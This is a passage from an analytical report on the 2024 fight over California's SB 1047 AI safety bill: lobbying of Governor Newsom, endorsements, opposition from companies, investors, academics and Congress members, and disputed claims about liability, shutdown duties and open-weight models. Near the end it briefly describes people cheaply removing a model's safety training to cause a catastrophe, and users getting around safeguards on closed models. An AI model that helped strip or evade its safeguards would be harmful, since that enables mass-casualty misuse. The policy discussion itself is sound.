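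Conover fits Ball's description of someone who dismissed part of the danger but still supported the bill. The other three do not, since George and Gordon-Levitt both spoke as people who accepted AI, and Astin had evidently studied the bill. Ball was right that some of the actors had other reasons for joining, but he generalised too much from them.

The alliance with the actors also required no concessions in the 2024 bill. Wiener had finished the text before they arrived, so he gave them no clause on likenesses or jobs in exchange for their support. Economic Security California Action, by contrast, very probably got its pricing rules into the early versions. Ball's worry makes more sense as a warning about future bills, which advocates might have to write with such partners from the start.

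### September: persuading one man

From 29 August the campaign had only the governor to persuade. Its web page *Join the SB 1047 coalition* gave supporters his telephone number, the keys to press, a script to read, a ready-made post for X and a model message for his online form. It provided no template for formal letters, because letters work best when each is different. Organisations could also sign a joint letter of support.

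About two weeks before the deadline, the campaign published a similar page, *Help spread the word!*, asking people with an online following to record short videos. The sponsors offered to supply talking points, draft a script or comment on the result. At least 11 SAG-AFTRA members posted in support of the bill before the artists' letter came out.

The sponsors reported that more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and that more than 7,000 people signed a petition run by Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The sponsors did not explain how they had counted the calls. Even if the figures are accurate, they show that the campaign could mobilise several thousand committed people, but little about what other Californians thought. Both sides used polls as evidence of wider public opinion.

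Nearly all the appeals to Newsom praised his record and asked him to live up to it. The script for callers included climate change and marriage equality. Arreaza addressed him as a fellow parent and brought up gun safety. Nunes told him that his support for women's rights was one reason women kept voting for him. Hendrycks suggested to The Verge that this could be Newsom's "Pat Brown moment", after the governor who signed a pioneering law on car exhaust in 1966 that other states then followed. The campaign evidently thought Newsom cared about his place in history and about national leadership, a reasonable assumption about a governor with obvious presidential ambitions.

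Newsom had given supporters some reason to think late pressure might work. In mid-September he told the Los Angeles Times that he had not decided on SB 1047. He said it was one of those rare bills where the outcome depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they are.

But in a public interview the same week, Newsom worried about the bill's effect on California's lead in AI, and some of the artists began to suspect he would veto it. The Verge's anonymous source said some felt he had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare while preparing to veto SB 1047, which they called the "big one". Others still trusted him to do the right thing. Ruffalo accused him of bowing to billionaires, according to the Daily Dot.

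### Which endorsements changed votes?

| Date in 2024 | New supporters | Stage of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| By 2 April | Imbue, Elicit, AI safety groups, Iron Workers | First Senate committee |
| By 18 June | SEIU California, Latino Community Foundation | Assembly privacy committee |
| 7 August | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | Eight days before the appropriations decision |
| By 19 August | Notion | Nine days before the Assembly vote |
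| 23 August | Saunders and Kokotajlo | Five days before the Assembly vote |
| 26 August | Musk | Two days before the Assembly vote |
| 9 September | Employees of AI companies | With the governor |
| Second week of September | SAG-AFTRA, NOW, Fund Her | With the governor |
| 17 September | ParentsTogether Action | With the governor |
| 24 September | More than 125 artists | With the governor |

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, when almost none of its famous supporters had spoken. The AI employees, the actors and the women's groups all wrote after the last legislative vote, so their letters cannot have helped the bill pass the legislature.

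The remaining supporters were the unions that joined early, the professors, the two former OpenAI employees and Musk. SEIU is the most plausible influence on legislators, because Democrats in Sacramento need union support at elections, but this is an inference from how California politics usually works. Muratsuchi had told one of the sponsors directly that he worried developers would leave the state, and patiently answering concerns like his may have influenced legislators as much as any well-known supporter did.

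Opposition in the Senate grew over the summer even as the list of supporters became longer and more distinguished. The endorsements may have limited that opposition or made no difference. The effect of the professors' letter is especially hard to assess because the appropriations committee, which released the bill a week later, was also weighing Anthropic's requests and the state's budget deficit.

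The supporters failed to persuade Newsom, who vetoed the bill. Before the veto, The Verge had asked whether the Hollywood letter would make a difference and found that nobody seemed sure. The artists had the personal connections to reach Newsom, but he had voiced his doubts a week before they wrote.

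## The opposing campaign by companies, investors and members of Congress

Opponents of SB 1047 contacted Newsom's office almost six months before the actors did. On 26 March 2024, eight trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee and sent a copy to the governor's legislative staff. Over the summer, venture capitalists, three of the largest AI developers, prominent academics and nine Democratic members of Congress joined the opposition.

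### Trade associations in the committees

The chamber (CalChamber, 2024) wrote jointly with TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association and other groups representing technology companies, manufacturers and advertisers. They shared Wiener's goal but wanted the federal government to set the rules. They objected to regulating the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and they thought liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. They also warned that developers of open-weight models could not report safety incidents without monitoring everyone who had downloaded the models.

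They preferred to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute to finish its work on standards. In an 8 May letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which SIIA (2024) published, the coalition again asked California to let the federal government go first.

Wiener's amendments dealt with many of the detailed complaints in the March letter. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for Assembly members on 23 August, acknowledged the changes on perjury and timing but said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. The associations compared a developer to an engine designer who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around the engine, although the bill by then required only reasonable care.

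The associations still objected to the size threshold, responsibility for other people's misuse, the checks on cloud customers, and state regulation itself. Wiener could not have resolved the last objection by amending the bill. The associations had raised it from the start, but their long lists of drafting problems made them look easier to satisfy than they were.

Other business groups sent letters in August. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to Wicks on 6 August that it feared the bill would stifle innovation and weaken American leadership, and pointed to the more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020 (NVCA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) and said that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits.

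On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress announced a joint letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (Chamber of Progress, 2024) lists free-market groups such as the R Street Institute and TechFreedom among the signers. In the text published by NetChoice (2024), another signer, the signers credited the bill's supporters with amending it in good faith but complained that it still regulated "model development instead of misuse".

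CalChamber (2024) and 13 other groups asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September. They quoted the warning he gave at a Berkeley symposium that spring against over-regulating and chasing "a shiny object". They said California had 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and could lose tens of millions of dollars in future tax revenue. They also offered to support an executive order or a different bill the following year, which gave Newsom a way to reject SB 1047 without seeming indifferent to safety.

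### Founders and investors

In June, the startup incubator Y Combinator released a letter against the bill signed by more than 140 founders of small companies. These founders could make a more sympathetic case than trade associations, which legislators expect to oppose new rules. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said the "grassroots letter" had "bubbled up" in less than 48 hours and represented "Little Tech", according to a Politico newsletter, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

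The Markup counted more than 130 signers and reported that Y Combinator had circulated the letter. Y Combinator was an investor with its own policy department, not a grassroots organisation, but the founders had real interests at stake. About half the companies that Y Combinator supported worked on AI, and many startups relied on open-weight models because they could not afford to train their own.

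The signers warned that California could lose its AI talent and that developers might go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They based the second claim on the perjury clause, which applied only to lies told to the state.

Y Combinator also invited Wiener to its headquarters in July, where he faced a "skeptical crowd", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. He told the audience that he supported open source and, The Markup reported, that he was open to giving up the Frontier Model Division. He removed the division from the bill in August.

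The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) campaigned more aggressively. It launched a website against the bill, according to the newsletter From the New World, which also strongly opposed the bill. On 1 July Wiener published a letter to a16z and Y Combinator, disputing several of their claims and inviting a16z to send a detailed proposal. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a long legal letter, rejecting what it took to be an accusation of fearmongering.

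The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies and argued that the bill would cover startups like them. As evidence, it wrote that several had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, though a company's total funding is not the cost of training one model. It also predicted that the thresholds would soon look absurd, like the 1990s American export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones.

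In the letter, the firm also challenged the bill's constitutionality. Under the US Constitution, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on trade between states clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm called the burdens of SB 1047 "tremendous" and the benefits "essentially nil", because it was already a crime to make a bioweapon or launch a large cyberattack. But those laws punish the attacker, whereas SB 1047 was about careless developers. The firm cited a recent Supreme Court case about pork, which California had won. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no court had to decide whether it was constitutional.

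The firm also argued that California could not regulate developers in other states, so companies could avoid the bill by moving. This claim weakened its constitutional argument, because a law that out-of-state developers could ignore would burden interstate commerce less.

Its objection to the sworn statements was stronger. Executives who had to estimate uncertain risks under penalty of perjury would hire lawyers, who would tell them to list every conceivable danger. The state would then learn very little from the statements. Wiener removed the perjury penalty two weeks later but kept the statements.

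Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, called a16z's campaign "confrontational, and dishonest". He thought it drew most of the attention online but did not necessarily have the most political influence. The companies that trained the models also wrote to legislators.

### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta had the most to lose from rules on open-weight models. People had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times by August, according to The Markup. In June, Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* described the letter as Meta's first public attack on state AI regulation.

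Sherman wrote that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because companies and governments were still working out how to test models. He also objected to its "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta argued that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for everything other people did with them, and that small businesses would then lose an affordable way to compete.

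Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". He added that some people in the industry opposed any regulation of AI, however narrow. Sherman was right that the tests were immature, but supporters saw this as a reason to pass the bill, since a legal duty would give companies an incentive to develop better ones.

Google told legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Microsoft also sent a long letter. The Markup noted that the big technology companies had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, which would have been awkward to attack in public just after former OpenAI employees spoke out.

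OpenAI did not come out against the bill until 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, addressed the company's letter to Wiener and copied it to Newsom and the legislature. OpenAI also emailed it to the press, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Also on 21 August, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

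Writing for OpenAI (2024), Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion and supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. He mainly argued that biological, chemical and nuclear threats are matters of national security, and that the federal government has the intelligence agencies, defence experts and technical institutes to deal with them. He wrote that states competing for the same scarce experts would leave the country less well protected. He also thought that federal officials should decide how openly companies could share their models, because the question involved export controls and competition with China.

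Kwon also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and he quoted a similar warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren. He preferred Biden's executive order and three bills in Congress. As he described them, the bills would support the AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education, and none would require a company to test a model. He would leave states to handle subjects such as biased hiring, deepfakes and the construction of data centres.

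Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of the bill, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. This was nearly right, since Kwon had mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state being in charge of them, not to what they would require.

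Wiener wrote that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", as quoted in *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. Kwon had himself cited OpenAI's commitments to the White House as evidence of progress. Wiener also dismissed the idea that companies would leave California, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. He had told the audience at Y Combinator that the industry predicted the same exodus before the state's 2018 privacy law and that it never happened.

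His answer dealt with companies moving their headquarters, but Lofgren had also suggested that they might stop releasing models in California, which would have let them avoid the law. Wiener had already told founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act. Kwon's preference for federal law was at least consistent with Altman's earlier request to Congress.

### The academics

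Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, was the most influential academic opponent. Universities cannot afford to train frontier models, so their researchers depend on models that companies publish. If developers stopped publishing them for fear of liability, a few companies would control both the technology and the research on it. Li called the bill "troubling" and said it "might protect the Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. In an opinion article for Fortune in early August, she argued that the bill was well meant but would harm American innovation.

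Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. He expected the new leaders to be Chinese, since three of the top six open models already were. Other researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against the bill.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wanted laws aimed at specific abuses, such as deepfake pornography. He also favoured watermarks on AI-generated material and more spending on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had long dismissed the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, so he saw little reason to regulate research on those grounds.

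A ban on deepfakes would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid, but anyone who agreed with LeCun that such catastrophes were remote could reasonably put present abuses first. The academics also had reason to worry about open models, because the bill would have made the original developer responsible for some misuse by others, and nobody could be sure how Meta would respond.

Some critics shared this concern but did not ask for the bill's defeat. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or distribute open software and models, wrote to Wiener on 8 August. They supported his goals, thanked his staff for listening and asked for changes to protect the open-source community.

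### Democrats in Congress

Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represented part of San Jose. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August, saying that she rarely commented on state bills but had not expected this one to advance so quickly. She argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on tests and guidance that did not yet exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought it neglected proven harms such as discrimination and misinformation.

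Lofgren cited a federal agency's July report, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict access to them for now. She also warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model with a "kill switch". Wiener had limited the shutdown requirement in June to copies the developer controlled, so this objection no longer applied to downloaded models. He replied on 11 August that he disagreed with several of her claims.

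On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called their request a rare intervention in state politics. Soon afterwards Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco, issued a statement calling SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed".

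Both the letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's Fortune article, according to a passage that Alexander quoted. Pelosi said Li was widely regarded as "California's top AI academic and researcher". Lofgren, however, relied on other research in her own letters and did not mention Li.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the fullest case against the bill in a letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. They acknowledged that the August amendments had greatly improved it, welcomed the new public reporting, and supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. But they considered AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", with researchers disagreeing even about definitions, and saw too little evidence for such a restrictive law.

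They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This was a serious alternative, since instructions for making a weapon are useless without materials and equipment, but it would not help against cyberattacks. They also argued that a developer in another state could still publish a dangerous model on the internet. The bill would have covered such a developer if it did business in California, but not if it had no ties to the state.

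Supporters often stressed that only a few large companies would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo saw a danger in this, because those companies might influence the regulator and use the rules to protect their power. Both had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal interference, but they thought states should defer to Congress on frontier AI.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that it was "frankly surprising" to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state. After the veto, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and other members to put the parts of SB 1047 they had praised into federal law (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). Lofgren welcomed the veto in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats (2024) and insisted that Congress and the administration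 were "both moving on AI governance".

Business opponents of the bill quickly began citing the Democrats' objections. Kwon cited Lofgren and Pelosi on 21 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna the next day, and CalChamber quoted Pelosi on 23 August and again in its September letter to Newsom. Democrats controlled both houses and the governor's office, so Pelosi's criticism probably helped the opponents more than another trade association letter would have. The Assembly passed the bill anyway, but the members of Congress had addressed their August letter to Newsom.

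### Charges of self-interest

Both sides accused their opponents of hiding a financial interest. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing and securing AI models. Critics pointed out that SB 1047 might have brought Gray Swan customers, because it would have required developers to test their models and hire auditors.

Hendrycks was accused of a conflict of interest and gave up his stake, which Alexander valued at about $20 million. Alexander blamed the accusation on "trolls", but it was fair, because someone who helps write a safety law should not stand to profit from it. Giving up the shares removed the conflict and made it much harder to believe that Hendrycks had backed the bill for money.

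Li's interest was less direct. She had founded World Labs, an AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported that the startup had raised $230 million. An opinion article in The Guardian accused her of having "parroted" the firm's talking points without disclosing the connection. The passage Alexander quoted made the same complaint about Fortune and the members of Congress who cited her.

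Fortune should have told its readers about Li's startup, World Labs. But the bill would have covered the company only if it had spent more than $100 million training a single model or more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered one. Other academics shared Li's concern about open research. Her institute received money from Google and IBM, according to Bloomberg Law, yet she argued that the bill would help large technology companies. a16z's investment in World Labs is a good reason to read her article critically, but it isn't evidence that the firm supplied her arguments.

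The Guardian also reported that an a16z partner had published the House members' letter before anyone else. This suggests that someone at the firm was in touch with at least one of the members' offices, but not that the firm wrote the letter.

Other opponents called SB 1047 a plot by large AI companies to shut out competitors. Wiener told a town hall that those companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He mentioned that TechNet opposed it. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, also opposed it. The claim became very hard to defend once OpenAI, Meta and Google had all come out against the bill.

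Some supporters of the bill attributed most of the industry's opposition to a wish to avoid regulation and liability. The socialist magazine Jacobin made this argument in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), and Gandhi similarly told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". This explanation fits Meta and the trade associations well, since they repeatedly complained about liability in their letters. It does not explain the opposition of Lofgren, who also criticised the bill for neglecting harms that the companies were already causing.

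### Lobbying money and donors

Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's legislature, governor's office and state agencies between January and June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). This included lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Companies list the bills they lobby on in their state filings but do not have to report spending on each one, so the amount spent on SB 1047 cannot be calculated. The total also excludes the campaign's three busiest months, which came after June, and spending by OpenAI, a16z and the trade associations.

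Personal contacts are even harder to trace. Politico's report on the veto, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), named the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway among those who fought the bill. Conway has long been active in San Francisco politics and has supported Newsom. Capitol Weekly described him as someone Newsom "listens to on all things tech", though he seldom appears at the Capitol.

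Some of the bill's supporters concluded that such connections were the deciding factor in the veto. The table separates the facts they reported from what they or others inferred. The facts come from Astral Codex Ten, The Guardian and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, all of which supported the bill.

| Person | Reported fact | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Conway | Gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and rallied technology companies behind it | Newsom owed him a favour |
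| Jason Kinney | A confidant of Newsom whom a16z hired as a lobbyist | He gave the firm special influence over Newsom |
| Nancy Pelosi | Had friends and donors among technology investors, and AI investments of her own | She was protecting her investments, or weakening Wiener as a rival to her daughter for her seat in Congress |
| Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna | Together received more than $4 million in contributions from the industry, nearly $1 million of it linked to Google | The contributions influenced their letter |

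Alexander himself called the theories about Pelosi "conspiratorial". The contributions to the three House members are also weak evidence. Companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, so the Google money would have come from its employees and political action committee. Many technology workers also live in or near these members' districts.

Kinney's case is more telling, because a company that hires a governor's confidant is presumably paying for access. The bill's supporters also had connections, including J.J. Abrams, who had donated to Newsom's 2022 campaign, but they had nothing comparable to a paid lobbyist from the governor's circle.

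Conway's donation came three years before the bill, and nobody has published an account of what he told Newsom about it. Lobbying reports might not record such a conversation, because a donor who calls the governor on his own behalf and without pay does not have to register as a lobbyist. Alexander listed Conway first among the people to whom Newsom might owe favours, but wrote only that Conway had "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and admitted that he did not fully understand Conway's reasons.

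## The disputed claims about startups, open models and liability

Whether the opponents' claims about SB 1047 were true is a separate question from why they fought it, which money and connections may explain in some cases. Many of the claims were about the bill's text, which Wiener amended several times, so a complaint that was fair in May could be false by September. Brookings distinguished misrepresentations of the text from disagreements over the philosophy of regulation, though opponents often put both in the same letter.

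### Could founders have gone to prison?

Y Combinator's letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their software. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview with one of the firm's partners, made the narrower claim that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new regulator could face jail for perjury.

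Andreessen Horowitz made the best case for worrying about perjury charges in its August letter to Wiener. Officers would have had to swear to forecasts, so the firm feared that a prosecutor might later pursue an officer who had left out a remote catastrophe. It argued that perjury in California requires only "willfulness", meaning that the person is willing to make the statement and knows the relevant facts.

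Wiener told Lawfare that the prison claim was "absolutely false", and Calvin replied that perjury means lying on purpose. Their argument was stronger, because even by the firm's definition, an officer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have known that the statement was wrong. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the bill's early June text, which also protected some honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption in good faith still complied with that part of the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other rules.

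Y Combinator's claim was false for every version of the bill. The narrower claim, that an officer of a covered company could be prosecuted for lying to the regulator, was accurate until August. The final bill had no criminal penalties, as the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* pointed out.

### Would the bill have crushed startups?

Wiener cited the $100 million threshold to reassure startups, but Andreessen Horowitz replied that technical progress would soon bring many of them over the bill's limits. The firm counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and noted that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year.

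The firm had used the wrong threshold. The figure of 3 × 10^25 operations applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The firm's three examples were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. All were new models, so the relevant limits were 10^26 operations and $100 million. The firm also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The safety duties fell on developers, and someone who modified a model became a developer only through very heavy fine-tuning.

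It was right about one gap. The June version set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, so as computing became cheaper, the bill could eventually have reached people on modest budgets. Wiener closed the gap in August by adding the $10 million condition.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* raised a less familiar objection. The bill fixed a model's cost when training began, so a company that trained a model for slightly more than $100 million would have had duties for as long as the model stayed in use, while a competitor that trained an equivalent model six months later, at lower prices, might have had none. The signers called this "nonsensical". The final text kept the rule, but it would mostly have helped latecomers, and startups are more likely than the leading laboratories to be latecomers.

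From 5 June, the claim that SB 1047 would regulate ordinary startups was false. The claim had more basis under the version the Senate passed, which included a test of similar performance. Calvin acknowledged on 80,000 Hours that some people in San Francisco would call a $20 billion company a startup, but he thought such a company could afford safety tests.

Startups could still have suffered indirectly. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that if a court ordered a developer to shut down a model, every business that relied on it might lose access overnight. The final text still allowed such an order. Calvin also acknowledged good-faith concerns that the bill might change the behaviour of the open-weight developers that startups relied on.

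### Did the bill require a kill switch?

Opponents said that the shutdown duty would end open-weight models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

The early June text gave critics some reason to worry. It defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy on machines held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, which could have included copies that customers ran on rented machines. It made an exception for models released under a standard, non-negotiated licence, as most open models are. The exception was hard to interpret, as the California Chamber of Commerce complained.

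The Assembly privacy committee rewrote the definition on 18 June. Its staff said developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware running a model rather than the model itself, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". In that draft, the words "controlled by a developer" limited the duty for derivatives but not for the covered model itself. The Legislature's final text applied the limit to both.

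Calvin said that Fei-Fei Li's article in Fortune was false on this point. The final text proves him right. The June wording was less clear, but the committee plainly intended the same result.

In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) compared the shutdown requirement to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers. He slightly overstated the case in saying that the bill would never require a developer to carry out a shutdown. A developer would have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and follow its protocol as written, so it would have been bound by the conditions it set.

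The separate shutdown duty on cloud companies could have affected a customer using a very large amount of computing power to run a downloaded model. But few startups use that much, and cloud companies can already switch off their customers' machines.

### Could developers foresee misuse?

The AI Alliance argued, according to Bloomberg Law, that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. After the veto, Bailey (2024) compared the bill's liability rules to punishing car manufacturers for accidents in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*. The privacy committee's staff favoured the bill but shared some of these doubts.

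Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for someone else's misuse of its model only if the attorney general showed that the developer had broken a duty, usually the duty of reasonable care.

Comparisons with cars help the bill's supporters more than its opponents. American courts have long expected carmakers to take reasonable care to protect people in foreseeable crashes. Calvin similarly argued that a carmaker can be liable for an engine that explodes when people misuse the car in a predictable way, if the company could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

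Calvin also gave an example from AI. Suppose Meta tests a future Llama model and finds that it can easily discover unknown security flaws in critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to refuse requests to find such flaws and publishes the weights. Someone then removes the safeguard for very little money and causes a catastrophe. Meta could hardly call the catastrophe unforeseeable, because its own tests had revealed the danger.

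The technical difficulty was more serious than the legal one. Labenz noted on The Cognitive Revolution that people who download a model can easily undo its safety training, and that research by Hendrycks and others on tamper-resistant safeguards was still at an early stage. Users also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the developer can fix the weakness or ban the user. If an open-weight model was dangerous enough, its developer might have had no reasonable precaution except to keep the weights private.

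This would have mattered only for very capable models. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, argued that near-term open models would be too weak to contribute materially to a critical harm, which the bill set at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. One commenter asked about deepfake pornography and fraud with cloned voices, but such abuses would almost never reach that threshold.

The claim that developers would be liable for misuse they could not foresee was wrong about every version of the bill, although the earlier standard of "reasonable assurance" was stricter than "reasonable care". The claim was still a fair warning about the most capable open models.

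### Would Meta have stopped publishing its models?

Meta might have decided against publishing a model even if it had concluded that doing so was legal. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that developers would probably keep their models closed because the bill did not specify which safeguards would protect them from liability. Ball wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the bill would make open models at the frontier "challenging, if not impossible", and explained that he meant future frontiers.

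Ball also worried that the state might require auditors to examine how people used a model, when an open-weight developer has no such records. Calvin expected the audit rules to deal only with how to conduct a fair audit. Under the final text, a bad audit report would not by itself have blocked a release, but nobody could promise how the state would write the rules.

According to Ball, Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had suggested that the agency would look unfavourably on companies that moved from open to closed models. Meta might have faced pressure from California to close its models and from the federal government to keep them open.

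Andreessen Horowitz cited decisions by Apple and Meta to withhold AI models from the European Union as evidence that large companies pull back when they dislike a law. Calvin answered that those decisions had more to do with antitrust and privacy rules, and that Meta, headquartered in California, could not avoid SB 1047 by withholding models from one market. His answer left out the likelier response, that Meta would stay in California and publish only its weaker models. The bill would still have applied to Meta's closed models, but outsiders could not have modified them.

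Some people who wanted strict rules accepted limits on open-source development. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) wrote that such development might be "substantially inhibited" under the spring version of the bill, but thought the danger justified this. Weil argued that developers should restrict access to a model if they could not be confident it was safe in the wrong hands, and wanted California to go further and impose strict liability.

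The best argument for caution was that a developer cannot recall a published model. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) wrote that he had supported open source all his life, but not regardless of the consequences. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. This violated the developer's terms of use, but the developer could no longer do anything about it. The example is a good reason to test models before publishing them, but it does not show that companies would have kept publishing them under SB 1047.

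Lessig thought the bill would make open models more popular. A company that builds a product on an unreasonably dangerous model can itself be sued, so it should prefer a model whose developer can stop a disaster. But Lessig also stressed that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so a business running its own copy would not have gained this protection. If the developer was still willing to publish the weights, the business would have had a published safety protocol and audit report, which might have reassured cautious customers such as banks and hospitals.

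The bill never took effect, so nobody knows whether Lessig or Ball was right about how companies would have responded. No version of SB 1047 banned open models, as supporters said, but they had not shown that the bill wouldn't harm those models.

### Was "reasonable care" too vague?

*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, complained that the bill's requirements were unclear. Andreessen Horowitz added that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. Ball worried that an ambitious prosecutor might bring a novel case on incomplete evidence, and that one bad ruling on what "materially enabled" meant could set the standard for the whole country.

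The sponsors answered that developers already had a legal duty to take reasonable care. Calvin thought many people in the industry had drawn the wrong lesson from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Companies have no general immunity for harm caused by a computer, and an open-source licence does not protect them from lawsuits by victims who never accepted it.

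Andreessen Horowitz replied by citing a 2022 California Supreme Court decision. Software companies usually have contracts with their users, and courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss when a contract covers the matter. This is a good argument against a dissatisfied customer's claim, but it would not help a developer much against strangers who were injured or whose property was destroyed.

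Wiener called it inaccurate to say that the bill imposed a significant new risk of liability. He was right that victims could already sue, but he understated the change. SB 1047 would have added penalties, allowed courts to issue orders before any harm occurred, and imposed specific duties that a developer could violate without hurting anyone.

Lessig quoted members of Congress as complaining that companies would have to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. Their complaint was outdated. It roughly described the spring version, which required developers of the riskiest models to "implement all covered guidance", but since 18 June the bill had only required them to "consider" that guidance.

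Critics were right that every version of the bill was vague, including the last. The August wording, "reasonable care", was better than "reasonable assurance" because lawyers and judges had long experience with that standard, though not with applying it to frontier models. For most new products, negligence law leaves courts to work out such details case by case.

Ball said his willingness to accept such uncertainty depended on how fast AI would improve. If models were going to make huge leaps every 18 to 24 months, he thought much stronger institutions would be necessary. If progress was about to level off, he saw little reason to give up the freedom to publish software without asking permission. Calvin thought the bill's reliance on liability made it sensible in either case.

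### Did AI safety belong to Congress?

Ball argued more fully for federal control than the trade associations did. He doubted that Texas would accept being "regulated by Sacramento" and feared that such conflicts could seriously divide the country. He also thought California had chosen the wrong agency. The Government Operations Agency, which he compared to the federal General Services Administration, mainly provides services such as personnel and computing to the rest of the state government. It had no experience regulating advanced technology or assessing national security threats.

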